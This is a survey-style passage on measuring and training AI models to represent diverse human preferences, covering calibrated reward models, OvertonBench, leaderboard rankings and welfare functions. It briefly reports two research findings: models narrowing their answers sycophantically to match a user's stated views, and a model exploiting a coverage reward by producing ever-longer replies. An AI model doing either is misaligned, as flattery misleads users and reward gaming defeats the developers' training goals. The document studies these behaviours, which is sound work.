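For films, raising β increased the new method's win rate to 0.78, the same as RLHF's, but reduced α to 0. When one group misreported its preferences, the probability of its favorite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new method with β = 1.

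The language model results are much weaker. The theory guarantees an α of 1 when there are only two groups, but in the expertise test one group got about a seventh of its share, hardly more than with DPO. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to decide which group each reply suited, and they say its errors obscured the effect of β. They acknowledge that measuring proportionality in language models is an open problem.

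### Matching every pairwise share with several reward models

A developer could also use several reward models instead of fitting everyone's preferences with one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a set of reward models whose weights add up to 1. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every prompt and every pair of replies, the reward models that score the first reply higher have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it.

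Micha's *Towards Pluralistic Alignment* gives an example with three annotators. Two rank the replies A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C. Two reward models, one for each ranking, can match the annotators' preferences perfectly if they are weighted 2/3 and 1/3. A single reward model with the majority's ranking would be wrong about A and B, always ranking A above B when only two-thirds of annotators do.

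Halpern and colleagues measure error by squaring the difference between the reward models' share and the annotators' share for each pair of replies, then averaging over prompts and over pairs drawn from the original model. For a pair that splits annotators 60–40, a single reward model has an error of at least (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Two equally weighted reward models that disagree have an error of (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01.

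To get an average error of at most ε, a developer needs no more than 1/(4ε) reward models, rounded up. The proof starts with k annotators drawn at random, each with a reward model that matches their preferences exactly. If a share p of the population prefers a reply, the share among the k annotators has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). The average error over all possible draws is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one draw has an average error of at most 1/(4k).

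The number of reward models needed doesn't depend on the size of the population or the number of prompts. For an error of 0.01, 25 reward models are enough, but the error is squared, so the typical gap is 10 percentage points. To reduce the typical gap to one point, an error of 0.0001, the formula gives 2,500 reward models, although a well-chosen set might be smaller.

The proof shows that a good set exists but doesn't help developers find it, because they never see anyone's complete preferences. A perfectly calibrated set is hard to find even with one prompt and exact knowledge of every pairwise share. For m replies, some set of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward models (46 for ten replies) is perfectly calibrated. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find such a set in polynomial time unless P = NP. Even deciding whether a given table of pairwise shares could come from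 any population of rankings is that hard.

### Removing extreme reward models

A calibrated set could still include a reward model that favors replies most people find unacceptable. To identify such models, Halpern and colleagues measure how often each reward model disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair of replies. They call a model an outlier if its disagreement rate exceeds c times the lowest rate any reward model could achieve plus (c + 1)√ε, where c is at least 2. They prove that outliers have at most 1/(c − 1) of the total weight, and that removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))².

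For example, suppose the error is 0.0001, the lowest possible disagreement is 10%, and c is 6. The developer can then remove every reward model that disagrees with annotators more than 67% of the time, and the error will be at most about 0.044.

That guarantee becomes useless when people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, one of the datasets Halpern and colleagues used, the more popular reply had only 63% support on average, so even the best reward model would disagree with a random annotator 37% of the time. If c is 3 or more, the cutoff is above 100% and nothing counts as an outlier. If c is less than 3, the error limit is above 0.25, which is worse than the error from giving every pair a 50–50 split.

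Disagreement with the population is also a poor test of whether a view is unacceptable. A reward model that accurately represents a small minority with unusual preferences would score badly on this test too, and removing it would take away that minority's share.

### Testing small sets of reward models

Halpern and colleagues build a set by training reward models one at a time. The first learns to predict the share of annotators who prefer each reply, rather than the majority's choice. Each later model learns from the errors that remain, and they then adjust all the weights. They built sets of eight from Llama 3 8B on four datasets.

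| Dataset | Average annotators per pair | Average support for the more popular reply |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 10 (AI reward models) | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 | 84% |

On prompts held out from training, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve, even one that always chose the majority's favorite. Using more than about six models made little further difference.

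On two of the datasets, though, a single reward model is easy to beat. A set made up of any reward model and its exact opposite, weighted equally, gives every pair a 50–50 split. These predictions contain no information about people's preferences, but their error is lower than the best single reward model's whenever average support for the more popular reply is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The results on the other two datasets are therefore better evidence, but one has AI annotators and the other concerns summaries of Reddit posts rather than divisive questions.

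The reward models did differ, but the differences may have little to do with people's opinions. When Halpern and colleagues had the models rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts, the rankings were only partly correlated. But on a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the top-ranked replies of five reward models were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in tone, emphasis and length.

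Evaluators can check calibration by collecting new votes, but small samples inflate the error. If 60% of the population prefers a reply and four random annotators vote on it, even a perfectly calibrated set will have an average measured error of 0.06. The inflation is the same for every set, so evaluators can still compare sets tested on the same data.

### What pairwise shares leave open

Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate language model on each reward model. A product could then show users replies from several models, let users choose a model, or randomly select a model for each reply, with probabilities given by the weights. The last option resembles random dictatorship, but it doesn't guarantee that answers appear in proportion to how many people like them best.

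Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to represent population 1 of the three-person populations, where each answer is one person's favorite. A set of models that gives weight 2/3 to the ranking A, B, C and weight 1/3 to C, B, A matches every pairwise share, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if each model gives its top answer, users get A two-thirds of the time, C one-third of the time, and B never. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't establish how often people would rank each answer first. To find that out, developers would have to ask people to rank several replies or choose the best of them.

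Reward models can also be calibrated on each question without matching the combinations of views people hold. Suppose half of one population wants both legal abortion and stricter gun laws, and the other half wants neither. In a second population, half want legal abortion but not stricter gun laws, and half want the reverse. Both populations split 50–50 on each question, so two reward models that each perfectly fit one half of the first population are also perfectly calibrated for the second. But everyone in the second population would disagree with each of the resulting models about either abortion or guns.

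Full rankings make it possible to protect people's favorites directly. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to represent n people's rankings with k rankings of equal weight. One requirement is that if at least t × n/k people place an answer in their top ℓ, that answer must also be in the top ℓ of at least t of the k rankings. With ℓ = 1, this protects favorites. They prove that there is always a set of k rankings that meets the requirement for every answer, t and ℓ, and they give an efficient way to find one.

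The same requirement for pairwise preferences is sometimes impossible to satisfy, even with four people and two rankings. But the counterexample needs 24 answers, and a computer search found no failures with seven or fewer. Both requirements can always be met together when preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that the answers lie along a line, such as from left to right, and people like an answer less the further it is from their favorite in either direction.

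Pairwise shares also can't distinguish lasting disagreement from inconsistent choices, as the earlier comparison of firm and wavering annotators showed. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that some people may have no preference but still have to pick a reply. All three can produce the same 60–40 split in a population of 100 people.

| | How often two people disagree | How often one person, asked twice, gives different answers |
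|---|---|---|
| 60 always choose A and 40 always choose B | 48% | 0% |
| All 100 choose A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 20 always choose A and 80 have no preference | 48% | 40% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two columns measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. Developers can therefore tell the first population from the second by asking some annotators the same question twice. To find out how many people have no preference, they also need to let annotators decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on simulated data and assumed that a person's two answers are independent. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their disagreements look more lasting than they are.

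## Testing model answers and leaderboards for representation

Most chatbots give one reply to each question, rather than sampling replies in proportion to people's preferences. A single reply can still represent people who disagree if it includes all their views. Sorensen and colleagues call a reply *Overton-pluralistic* if it contains every reasonable answer to the question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. The researchers count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

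### How OvertonBench measures coverage

Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned this idea into a test called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The test has 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on subjects such as gun control and tariffs, and the other 45 come from PRISM and cover topics such as religion, work and family. Each participant answered three questions, which gives about 60 people per question. For each question, participants did three things:

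1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read replies from eight models and rated how well each one represented their view, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".

Software adapted from Polis then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what the possible opinions were. The groups were fairly coherent, with people approving on average 85% of the statements written by others in their group and 49% of those written by people outside it.

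A reply covers a group if the group's members give it an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The reply's coverage is the fraction of groups it covers. A model's *OvertonScore* is the average coverage of its replies across all questions.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues' formal definition is slightly different, because it requires a majority of the people with a viewpoint to feel represented. If five people rate a reply 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel represented, but the group doesn't count as covered when their ratings are averaged, because the average is 3.4.

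### Small groups count as much as large ones

On gun control, the software found six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, one with 61% of participants and one with about 5%. Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and would have been the same if it had covered the two smallest groups. The other seven models covered none.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a weighted score, in which each group counts in proportion to its size, because counting groups equally may be impractical when there are many rare opinions. On gun control, o4-mini's weighted score was 0.66. The weighted and unweighted scores can rank models differently. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 covered four of nine groups, which together contained 7% of participants, while GPT-4.1 covered three groups containing 41%.

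Some of the groups that the software found were tiny, and on a question about firing government workers it found 19. On diversity programs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one group out of four, for a score of 0.25. Weighted by group size, its score was only 0.017, which means the group was one person out of about 60. OvertonBench doesn't separately check whether a view is reasonable, so one unusual participant can count as much as a majority.

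Small groups are also easier to cover by luck. Suppose each person is equally likely to rate a reply 5 or 2. The reply will cover a group of one person half the time, but it will almost never cover a large group, because the large group's average will be close to 3.5.

### What the scores show

The table gives each model's scores, adjusted for differences between questions. The last three rows are reference points.

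| | Groups count equally | Groups weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Covering one group per question | 0.169 | |
| Covering only the largest group | | 0.524 |
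| Covering every group that any model covered | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The average reply left about six in ten groups without a view they recognized as their own. Most differences between models are too small to distinguish from chance. When each group counts equally, only Gemma differs clearly from the average.

On the weighted score, a reply that satisfied only the largest group would score higher than every model except DeepSeek V3. So models often failed to represent even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view don't always agree on whether a reply represents it, which makes it hard for a large group to reach an average of 4.

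For about three groups in ten, no model reached the threshold, so even a user who read all eight replies would not have seen every view well represented.

A model's rank depends heavily on the subject of the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini came first with 0.358 and DeepSeek V3 came last with 0.219. On the everyday questions from PRISM, DeepSeek V3 came first with 0.492 and o4-mini came seventh with 0.395. A developer who tested only one set would therefore choose a different model from a developer who tested only the other. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also ranked o4-mini first in an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions.

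The threshold matters less. Lowering it in steps from 4 to 3.6 did not change the top three models, although the order of the others changed somewhat.

### How OvertonBench differs from justified representation

Both standards test whether a group gets something it supports. JR protects a group only if it makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of places in the slate, while OvertonBench has no minimum size. On gun control, o4-mini missed four groups that together contained about 34% of participants. If these groups were equal in size, each would contain about 8.5%. If o4-mini's reply is treated as a slate of passages, JR would not protect any of them unless the slate had at least 12 places.

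OvertonBench also demands more for each group, because it requires an average rating of at least 4 instead of approval from a single member.

On the other hand, JR is much stricter when a slate leaves out a large group. Suppose a reply about gun control represented the five smaller groups and left out the 61% who wanted stricter laws. Its OvertonScore for that question would be 5/6, or 0.83, twice the average score of the best model. But if the reply is treated as a slate of two or more passages, it would fail JR, assuming everyone in the majority would approve of the same missing passage and none of them approved of any passage in the reply.

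An evaluator can't check JR from OvertonBench's data, because participants rated whole replies rather than separate passages. The ratings don't show which passage made someone feel represented, or whether two people who gave low ratings would have approved of the same addition.

### Representation and political neutrality

The political questions came from Model Slant, a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which people compared pairs of replies and judged which way they leaned. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results with Model Slant's on the seven models and 15 questions that appear in both studies. Models that represented more groups tended to be judged more slanted toward Democrats, and the correlation between OvertonScore and neutrality was −0.41. The model with the highest OvertonScore on the political questions, o4-mini, was the second most slanted in Model Slant's full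 results.

Seven models are too few to establish a general trade-off. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance more than a third of the time. But o4-mini's results show that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues give a plausible reason. A vague, centrist reply may seem neutral to readers because it doesn't argue for anything, but people with definite opinions won't find those opinions in it. A reply that clearly states several opinions gives more people something they recognize, but also more to object to.

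### Replacing human ratings with predictions

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict people's ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other models' replies to the same question, and had it predict how the person would rate a new reply. They tested this only on the political questions.

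The predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging the person's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the language model added little.

The paper's main evidence for the automated test is a rank correlation of 0.88 with human results, which is only slightly higher than chance would give under the method used. For each of the eight models in turn, the researchers replaced that model's human ratings with predictions, recalculated the scores and compared the new ranking with the original. They then averaged the eight correlations. Because the other seven models kept their human ratings each time, placing the remaining model at random would have given an average correlation of about 0.84.

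A harder test is to rank all eight models by their predicted scores. Calculated from the scores in the paper, the correlation between this ranking and the human one is only 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is seventh in the human ranking but first in the predicted one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions overrated Claude, and recommend the automated test only for narrowing down the models before a study with people.

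They also used it to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini. For the original eight models, predicted scores differed from human scores by 0.05 on average and by as much as 0.10, so the gaps between Grok 4, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini are too small to rank the three reliably.

### Training models to include more views

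A developer can also use coverage as a training target. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to list several perspectives on a situation and then summarize them. Their main reward was the share of reference perspectives that the model's list matched. Software matched sentences by similarity, pairing each sentence in the list with at most one reference perspective. To discourage repetition, they added a smaller reward for the share of listed perspectives that were distinct.

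When trained without the smaller reward, the model learned to exploit the larger one with replies that kept getting longer. The share of distinct perspectives fell from about 98% to 90%, while coverage hardly changed. OvertonBench doesn't penalize length either, so training a model to maximize its OvertonBench score might produce long replies that mention as many views as possible.

Fu and colleagues tested their models on an adjusted version of OvertonBench and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict the ratings. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 0.428. The untrained version scored 0.337 when the researchers asked it for multiple perspectives. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 0.441 with the same kind of request.

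These scores aren't comparable with the human results because the test and the source of the ratings were both different. Fu and colleagues also describe the reference perspectives in the training data as human, but a language model wrote them and people only reviewed them. Any view the model left out could not earn a reward.

A coverage score also doesn't identify what is missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) objects that studies of Overton pluralism don't discuss which topics a model leaves out or what follows from leaving them out. It proposes measuring which themes become more or less prominent in a model's answers. Two models that each cover 40% of viewpoints might omit different ones, and a developer would need to know which are missing to fix the problem.

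### When the model knows what the user thinks

OvertonBench's questions don't reveal the user's opinion, but people often reveal theirs when they talk to a chatbot. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) tests how models reply when they do. Its method, PluralEval, splits comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into short claims that each express one opinion, groups similar claims, and checks how many of the resulting opinions a model's reply includes.

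When Mundada and colleagues told the models what a user believed, the replies covered fewer opinions. The researchers attribute this to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

A model could include every major view when someone asks a neutral question, yet in practice give each user mostly their own opinion. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that this defeats the purpose of pluralism, especially for people with minority views, who hear their own beliefs repeated back to them. The paper criticizes existing definitions of pluralism for requiring only that all views appear somewhere in a model's behavior.

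Sycophancy would also distort a test that asked people to rate personalized replies. If a model told everyone what they already believed, they might all say it represented their view perfectly. OvertonBench avoids this problem because everyone who gets a question rates the same eight replies. But for the same reason, it can't detect the narrowing that PluralEval found.

Peer reviewers of Mundada and colleagues' PluralEval paper pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and that most of the analysis treats rare and popular opinions alike. They also asked for evidence that higher scores match people's sense of whether a reply is pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues responded that they would describe their results as specific to Reddit.

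Wu and Bodhwani point out that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints its data collection reveals. OvertonBench's viewpoints come from a sample of Americans, and PluralEval's come from people who chose to comment in a thread. A reply could cover every view in one set and miss many in the other, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to name the population and record who judged each view reasonable.

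### How a leaderboard turns votes into a ranking

A person who dislikes one model's answers can switch to another, and many people use leaderboards to decide which models to try. LMArena gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score for quality, choosing the scores that make its collected votes most likely. It gives less weight to each vote on pairs of models that it shows more often, so that those pairs don't dominate the scores.

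The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who is voting. It treats every vote as coming from the same average user, whose choices vary only by chance. If every pair of models gets equal weight, the resulting order is the same as ranking models by their average win rate.

Haghtalab and colleagues' six-model example shows what this can hide. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in reverse, so model *a* beats each of the others 60% of the time. Model *b* loses to *a* but beats the other four, so it wins 56% of the time on average. The averages fall to 40% for *f*, so the leaderboard lists the models in alphabetical order.

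The top three models, taken as a slate, fail local stability. It allows no more than a third of users to prefer any one missing model to everything on a slate of three, but 40% prefer *d* to *a*, *b* and *c*. The top four and top five also fail, because the limits fall to 25% and 20% and the same 40% prefer *e* to all of the top four and *f* to all of the top five.

The second population produces the same leaderboard, but everyone's favorite is in the top three, so there the slate passes.

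In this case, a more cautious ranking, *a, f, b, c, d, e*, is locally stable at every cutoff in both populations. In the second population, however, *c* drops out of the top three, so 20% of users no longer find their favorite there. A platform that knew which preferences occur together in the same users could avoid this loss.

### Building a locally stable ranking

Because some populations have no locally stable slate, Haghtalab and colleagues look for a slate of k models where the share of users who prefer any one missing model is at most γ/k, for some fixed number γ. Setting γ to 1 gives exact local stability.

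Their algorithm adapts an earlier method that required every user's full ranking. It fills the k places over several rounds, starting with half of them:

1. It finds a lottery over possible sets of k/2 models. For any given model, the chance that a random user prefers it to everything in a randomly drawn set is at most about 2/k.
2. It chooses one of these sets. A user counts as satisfied if the best model in the chosen set is, for them, at least as good as the best model in a quarter of the lottery's draws. There is always a set that satisfies at least three-quarters of users.
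3. It adds that set to the slate, sets the satisfied users aside, and repeats the process for the rest with half as many places.

The limit on γ comes from adding up the rounds. A satisfied user who prefers a missing model to the chosen set must also prefer it to at least a quarter of the lottery's draws. In the first round, such users therefore make up at most four times the lottery's limit, or 8/k of the population. The next round has half as many places, which doubles the lottery's limit, but at most a quarter of users remain, so it adds at most 4/k. Later rounds add at most 2/k, 1/k and so on, for a total of at most 16/k.

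So γ is at most about 16, or slightly more because the algorithm has to estimate users' preferences from samples. This guarantee limits the share of users who prefer a missing model only when the slate has more than 16 models. With k = 10, for example, the limit would be 160% of users.

Extending the method to a full ranking weakens the guarantee again. Haghtalab and colleagues run the algorithm for slates of one, two, four, eight and so on, then list the models in that order, skipping repeats. The top k models always include a complete slate at least a quarter as large as k, so the proven limit becomes four times as high, or about 64.

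They also propose a simpler version that has no comparable guarantee. It adds one model at a time, choosing each for the users who are still unsatisfied.

Both versions need more from users than a typical leaderboard does. Because they choose each user's comparisons based on earlier answers, they can't use votes that a site has already collected. In one simulated run, the version with the guarantee needed 39,080 users, half of whom made at least 24 comparisons.

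A stronger requirement, *proportionality for solid coalitions*, would give larger groups extra places if their members all rank the same set of models above the rest. But Haghtalab and colleagues prove that if each user ranks only k of the models, no method can reliably check whether a slate of k models meets this requirement, no matter how many users are asked.

### Testing the rankings on LMArena data

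Because their algorithms can't use existing votes, Haghtalab and colleagues built simulated users from LMArena data. They calculated a Bradley–Terry ranking of the 20 highest-ranked models for each of the 20 largest categories of prompts. They then gave each simulated user a random variation on one of these rankings, generating more users from larger categories.

When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the standard leaderboard violated local stability for the top four and the top five. With more variation, it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it never failed, because users no longer formed large groups with the same preferences. Both new methods were locally stable at every cutoff, far better than their worst-case limits. The simpler method did slightly better than the one with the guarantee.

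The groups in this simulation are categories of prompts, not kinds of people. A real user may ask for both help with code and a poem, but the simulation treats these as two users with fixed preferences. The result is therefore evidence that a single ranking can neglect some uses of AI models, but it doesn't show that LMArena neglects groups such as women, older people or conservatives, because the researchers didn't use data on any such group.

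The violation may also have been fairly harmless, because local stability depends on how many people prefer a missing model, not how much they prefer it. In the two largest categories, which supplied about 30% of users, the top model was a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the standard leaderboard ranked sixth. This would explain why the top three models passed, with a limit of 33%, while the top four and top five failed, with limits of 25% and 20%. But a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on the leaderboard and second in the larger of the two categories, so those users would lose little by choosing it instead.

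If the main problem is that different models suit different tasks, a site could publish a separate ranking for each task. Haghtalab and colleagues note that others have already developed leaderboards that adapt to the user's prompt. Their own method is more useful when a site has to publish one list, or doesn't know which groups to look for, because nobody has to define the groups in advance.

### Choosing which tests to run

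Many leaderboards rank models by their results on a collection of tests rather than by users' votes. Running every test is expensive, so some collections have a shorter "lite" version. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) ask what would make the shorter version representative, treating each test, or *metric*, as a voter that ranks the models.

Their first requirement, *positional representation*, protects models from losing credit for results they achieved on many tests. The evaluator chooses a group size, g. For any rank, a model that places at that rank or better on at least g tests must do so on at least one test in the shorter version, on at least two if it does so on 2g tests, and so on. For example, suppose there are 100 tests and g is 10. If a model comes first on 23 of them, it must come first on at least two of the tests selected. If it comes first or second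 on 76, it must do so on at least seven.

This resembles JR, with tests that rank the same model highly in place of people who approve the same item. However, n/g tests are not always enough, as Procaccia and colleagues show in an example with four tests and six models.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x | x | w | w |
| Second | y | z | y | z |
| Third | u | v | v | u |
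| Fourth | z | y | z | y |
| Fifth | v | u | u | v |
| Sixth | w | w | x | x |

With g = 2, an evaluator needs at least three tests to represent the four, not the two one would hope for. If the evaluator keeps only tests 1 and 2, model *w* comes last on both, even though it comes first on half of the full collection. Every other pair also leaves out some model that deserves a place.

Halpern and colleagues' method in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* avoids this difficulty because it can create new rankings instead of reusing existing ones, but a new ranking cannot replace a test that someone can run on a model.

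*Positional proportionality* prevents a shorter version from overstating how often a model ranks highly, which positional representation does not. It requires the share of tests on which a model ranks above each cutoff to stay within a margin ε of its original value. If a model comes first on 20% of all tests and ε is 4 percentage points, it must come first on 16% to 24% of those selected. Any method that scores models from 0 to 1 by their position on each test will then give every model an average within ε of its original one.

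Procaccia and colleagues compared their selections with shorter versions already in use.

| | All metrics | Metrics in the existing short version | What they rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 141 | 24 | 120 language models |
| HELM | 34 | 7 | 67 language models |
| Cal Hospital Compare | 50 | 12 | 282 hospitals |

In all three cases, they found a smaller selection that met each requirement more strictly than the existing one. They also showed how to add metrics to an existing version, for evaluators who have reasons to keep their current metrics.

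A selection of tests that represents the full collection well may still represent people badly. If the collection is mostly about mathematics, a representative selection will be too, whatever users want from the models. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that their method copies any bias in the full collection. They also can't guarantee that tests chosen for today's models will represent the full collection's results for later ones.

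A more general version of the method lets evaluators name groups of tests that the selection must represent, such as all the tests in Spanish or the tests an expert considers important. Evaluators could ask users instead of experts, so that the selection would have to reflect what those users care about. This would require surveying users and deciding which ones to include.

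## Where the standards agree, where they conflict, and what it costs

Aggregate welfare, opinion matching and proportional representation can rank the same models in different orders. In a constructed example, 100 people disagree about a question with three possible answers. Sixty favor answer *a*, 40 favor answer *b*, and answer *c* is a compromise halfway between the two. Each person gets a utility of 1 from their favorite answer, 0 from the opposite one and 0.7 from the compromise.

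One model always gives *c*, another always gives *a*, and a third gives *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40% of the time.

| Model | Mean utility | OpinionQA's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always *c* | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Always *a* | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 60% *a*, 40% *b* | 0.52 | 1.0 |

The two standards rank the models in opposite orders. The third model has the lowest mean utility, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, because the 60 people get their favorite only 60% of the time and the 40 people get theirs only 40% of the time.

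OpinionQA's formula uses the order of the options, here *a*, *c*, *b*, so the largest possible distance is 2. If a model always gives *c*, all its answers have to move one step to match the public, which gives a distance of 1 and a score of 0.5. If it always gives *a*, 40% of its answers have to move two steps, which gives a distance of 0.8 and a score of 0.6.

Justified representation (JR) applies to a slate of answers, so suppose an evaluator collects ten replies from each model. The model that always gives *a* fails, because 40 people agree on *b* and get no reply they approve of. The mixed model passes unless all ten of its replies are the same, which happens about 0.6% of the time. The model that always gives *c* passes if people approve of an answer worth 0.7 to them, and fails if they approve only of their favorite.

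Drawing replies at random is a less reliable way to represent smaller groups. If ten of the 100 people shared a favorite answer that nobody else chose, a model that matched opinion perfectly would still omit it from 35% of its ten-reply slates.

### Why mean utility favors a single answer

A model's mean utility is the sum of its answers' average utilities, each weighted by the probability that the model gives that answer. The averages here are 0.6 for *a*, 0.4 for *b* and 0.7 for *c*. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no mix of answers can have a higher mean utility than the best single answer. A mix can equal it only if all the answers in the mix tie for the highest average utility.

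Under opinion matching, a model gets a perfect score only if its distribution of responses equals the population's distribution of opinions, so a model that always gives the same answer loses points when opinion is divided.

The mixed model would not have the highest mean utility whatever the compromise *c* was worth. If *c* were worth less than 0.6, always giving *a* would have the highest mean utility. If a share s of people favors the more popular of two answers, matching opinion lowers mean utility by (1 − s)(2s − 1) compared with always giving the popular answer. The loss is 0.08 for a 60–40 split and peaks at 0.125 for a 75–25 split. It is zero when everyone agrees, because there is nothing to mix, and at 50–50, because the two answers have equal mean utility.

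A model that knew each user's opinion could do well on both standards by giving everyone their favorite answer. Mean utility would be 1, and the answers overall would still split 60–40. But each user would hear only what they already believed, which is the sycophancy problem described earlier.

### Maximizing the product of utilities

Welfare and opinion matching can agree under a different welfare function, Nash welfare, which is highest when the product of everyone's utilities is highest. Suppose there is no compromise and the model gives *a* with probability p. Sixty people then have an expected utility of p and 40 have 1 − p, so the product is p⁶⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰. This is highest at p = 0.6, which is also the share of people who prefer *a*.

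The logarithm of the product is 60 log p + 40 log(1 − p). A small increase in p raises the first term at a rate of 60/p and lowers the second at a rate of 40/(1 − p). The two rates are equal when p is 0.6, so Nash welfare is highest at a 60–40 split. The smaller group keeps a share because the rates depend on how much each group already has. Under mean utility the rates are always 60 and 40, so the larger group gets everything.

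Among the welfare functions with the setting α, only the geometric mean (α = 1) gives both groups their exact shares. At α = 0.5, the best model gives *a* 69% of the time, and at α = 2 it does so 55% of the time. Maximizing the minimum utility gives a 50–50 split whatever the sizes of the groups. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) objects that this approach treats people with identical preferences as one person.

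The result for Nash welfare extends to populations with many overlapping groups. Economists have studied maximizing Nash welfare as a way to divide a budget among projects, and *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) points out that budget shares can also be read as probabilities. Suppose each person approves of some answers, and their utility is the probability of getting one of them. According to *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026), maximizing Nash welfare then satisfies *average fair share*. This means that if a share s of the population approves of the same answer, the average utility of those people is at least s.

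The proof uses the fact that, at the maximum, moving a little probability to any answer x can't increase the product. This implies that the sum of 1/u over everyone who approves of x, where u is a person's utility, is at most n, the size of the population. Any group's average utility is at least its size divided by its sum of 1/u. If everyone in a group approves of x, that sum is at most n, so the group's average utility is at least its size divided by n.

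An example from the same paper has seven people and three answers, called *x*, *y* and *z* here. Two people approve only *x*, three approve *x* and *y*, one approves *y* and *z*, and one approves only *z*. Mean utility is highest if the model always gives *x*, which always satisfies five people and never satisfies the other two. Nash welfare is highest if the model gives *x* two-thirds of the time, *z* a quarter of the time and *y* one-twelfth of the time. The two people who approve *z* then have an average utility of 0.292, just above their 0.286 share of the population, but mean utility is 0.60, down from 0.71 when the model always gives *x*.

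Nash welfare doesn't always lead to a mix. In the *a*, *b*, *c* example, what it favors depends on how much the compromise is worth to everybody:

| Utility of *c* | Model with the highest Nash welfare |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | *a* 60%, *b* 40% |
| 0.55 | *c* 89%, *a* 11% |
| 0.6 or more | *c* 100% |

In general, Nash welfare is highest when the model always gives the compromise, provided the compromise is worth at least as much as the larger group's share of the population. Above that point, the mean and the minimum are also highest when the model always gives the compromise, so the choice between the three measures makes no difference. All three then conflict with opinion matching, because nobody would choose *c* in a survey.

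Compromises this good may be common, since Stray and colleagues found replies on contested issues that both supporters and opponents tended to approve of. But their approval scale differs from the one in this example, because people didn't necessarily rate a reply favoring their own side at 1 or one favoring the other side at 0.

The link between Nash welfare and proportional shares also depends on scoring expected utility. With the 60–40 mix, 48% of users get the answer they oppose on any given occasion. If an evaluator applied the geometric mean to the utilities users actually experience, a single user with a utility of 0 would make the score 0.

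### Diminishing returns on a slate

The total number of approvals on a slate behaves like mean utility. An item adds the same amount to the total whatever else is on the slate, so the best slate by this measure has the k most approved items. Proportional approval voting (PAV) behaves more like Nash welfare, because each further item a person approves adds less to the score than the one before.

*Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (Baychkov, 2026) describes total approvals, PAV and coverage with a single formula. A person who approves t items on the slate adds w(1) + w(2) + … + w(t) to the slate's score, and the rules differ only in the weights w. The table shows what each rule chooses in the earlier 60/40 example with ten places.

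| Weights | Majority items | Minority items |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … (total approvals) | 10 | 0 |
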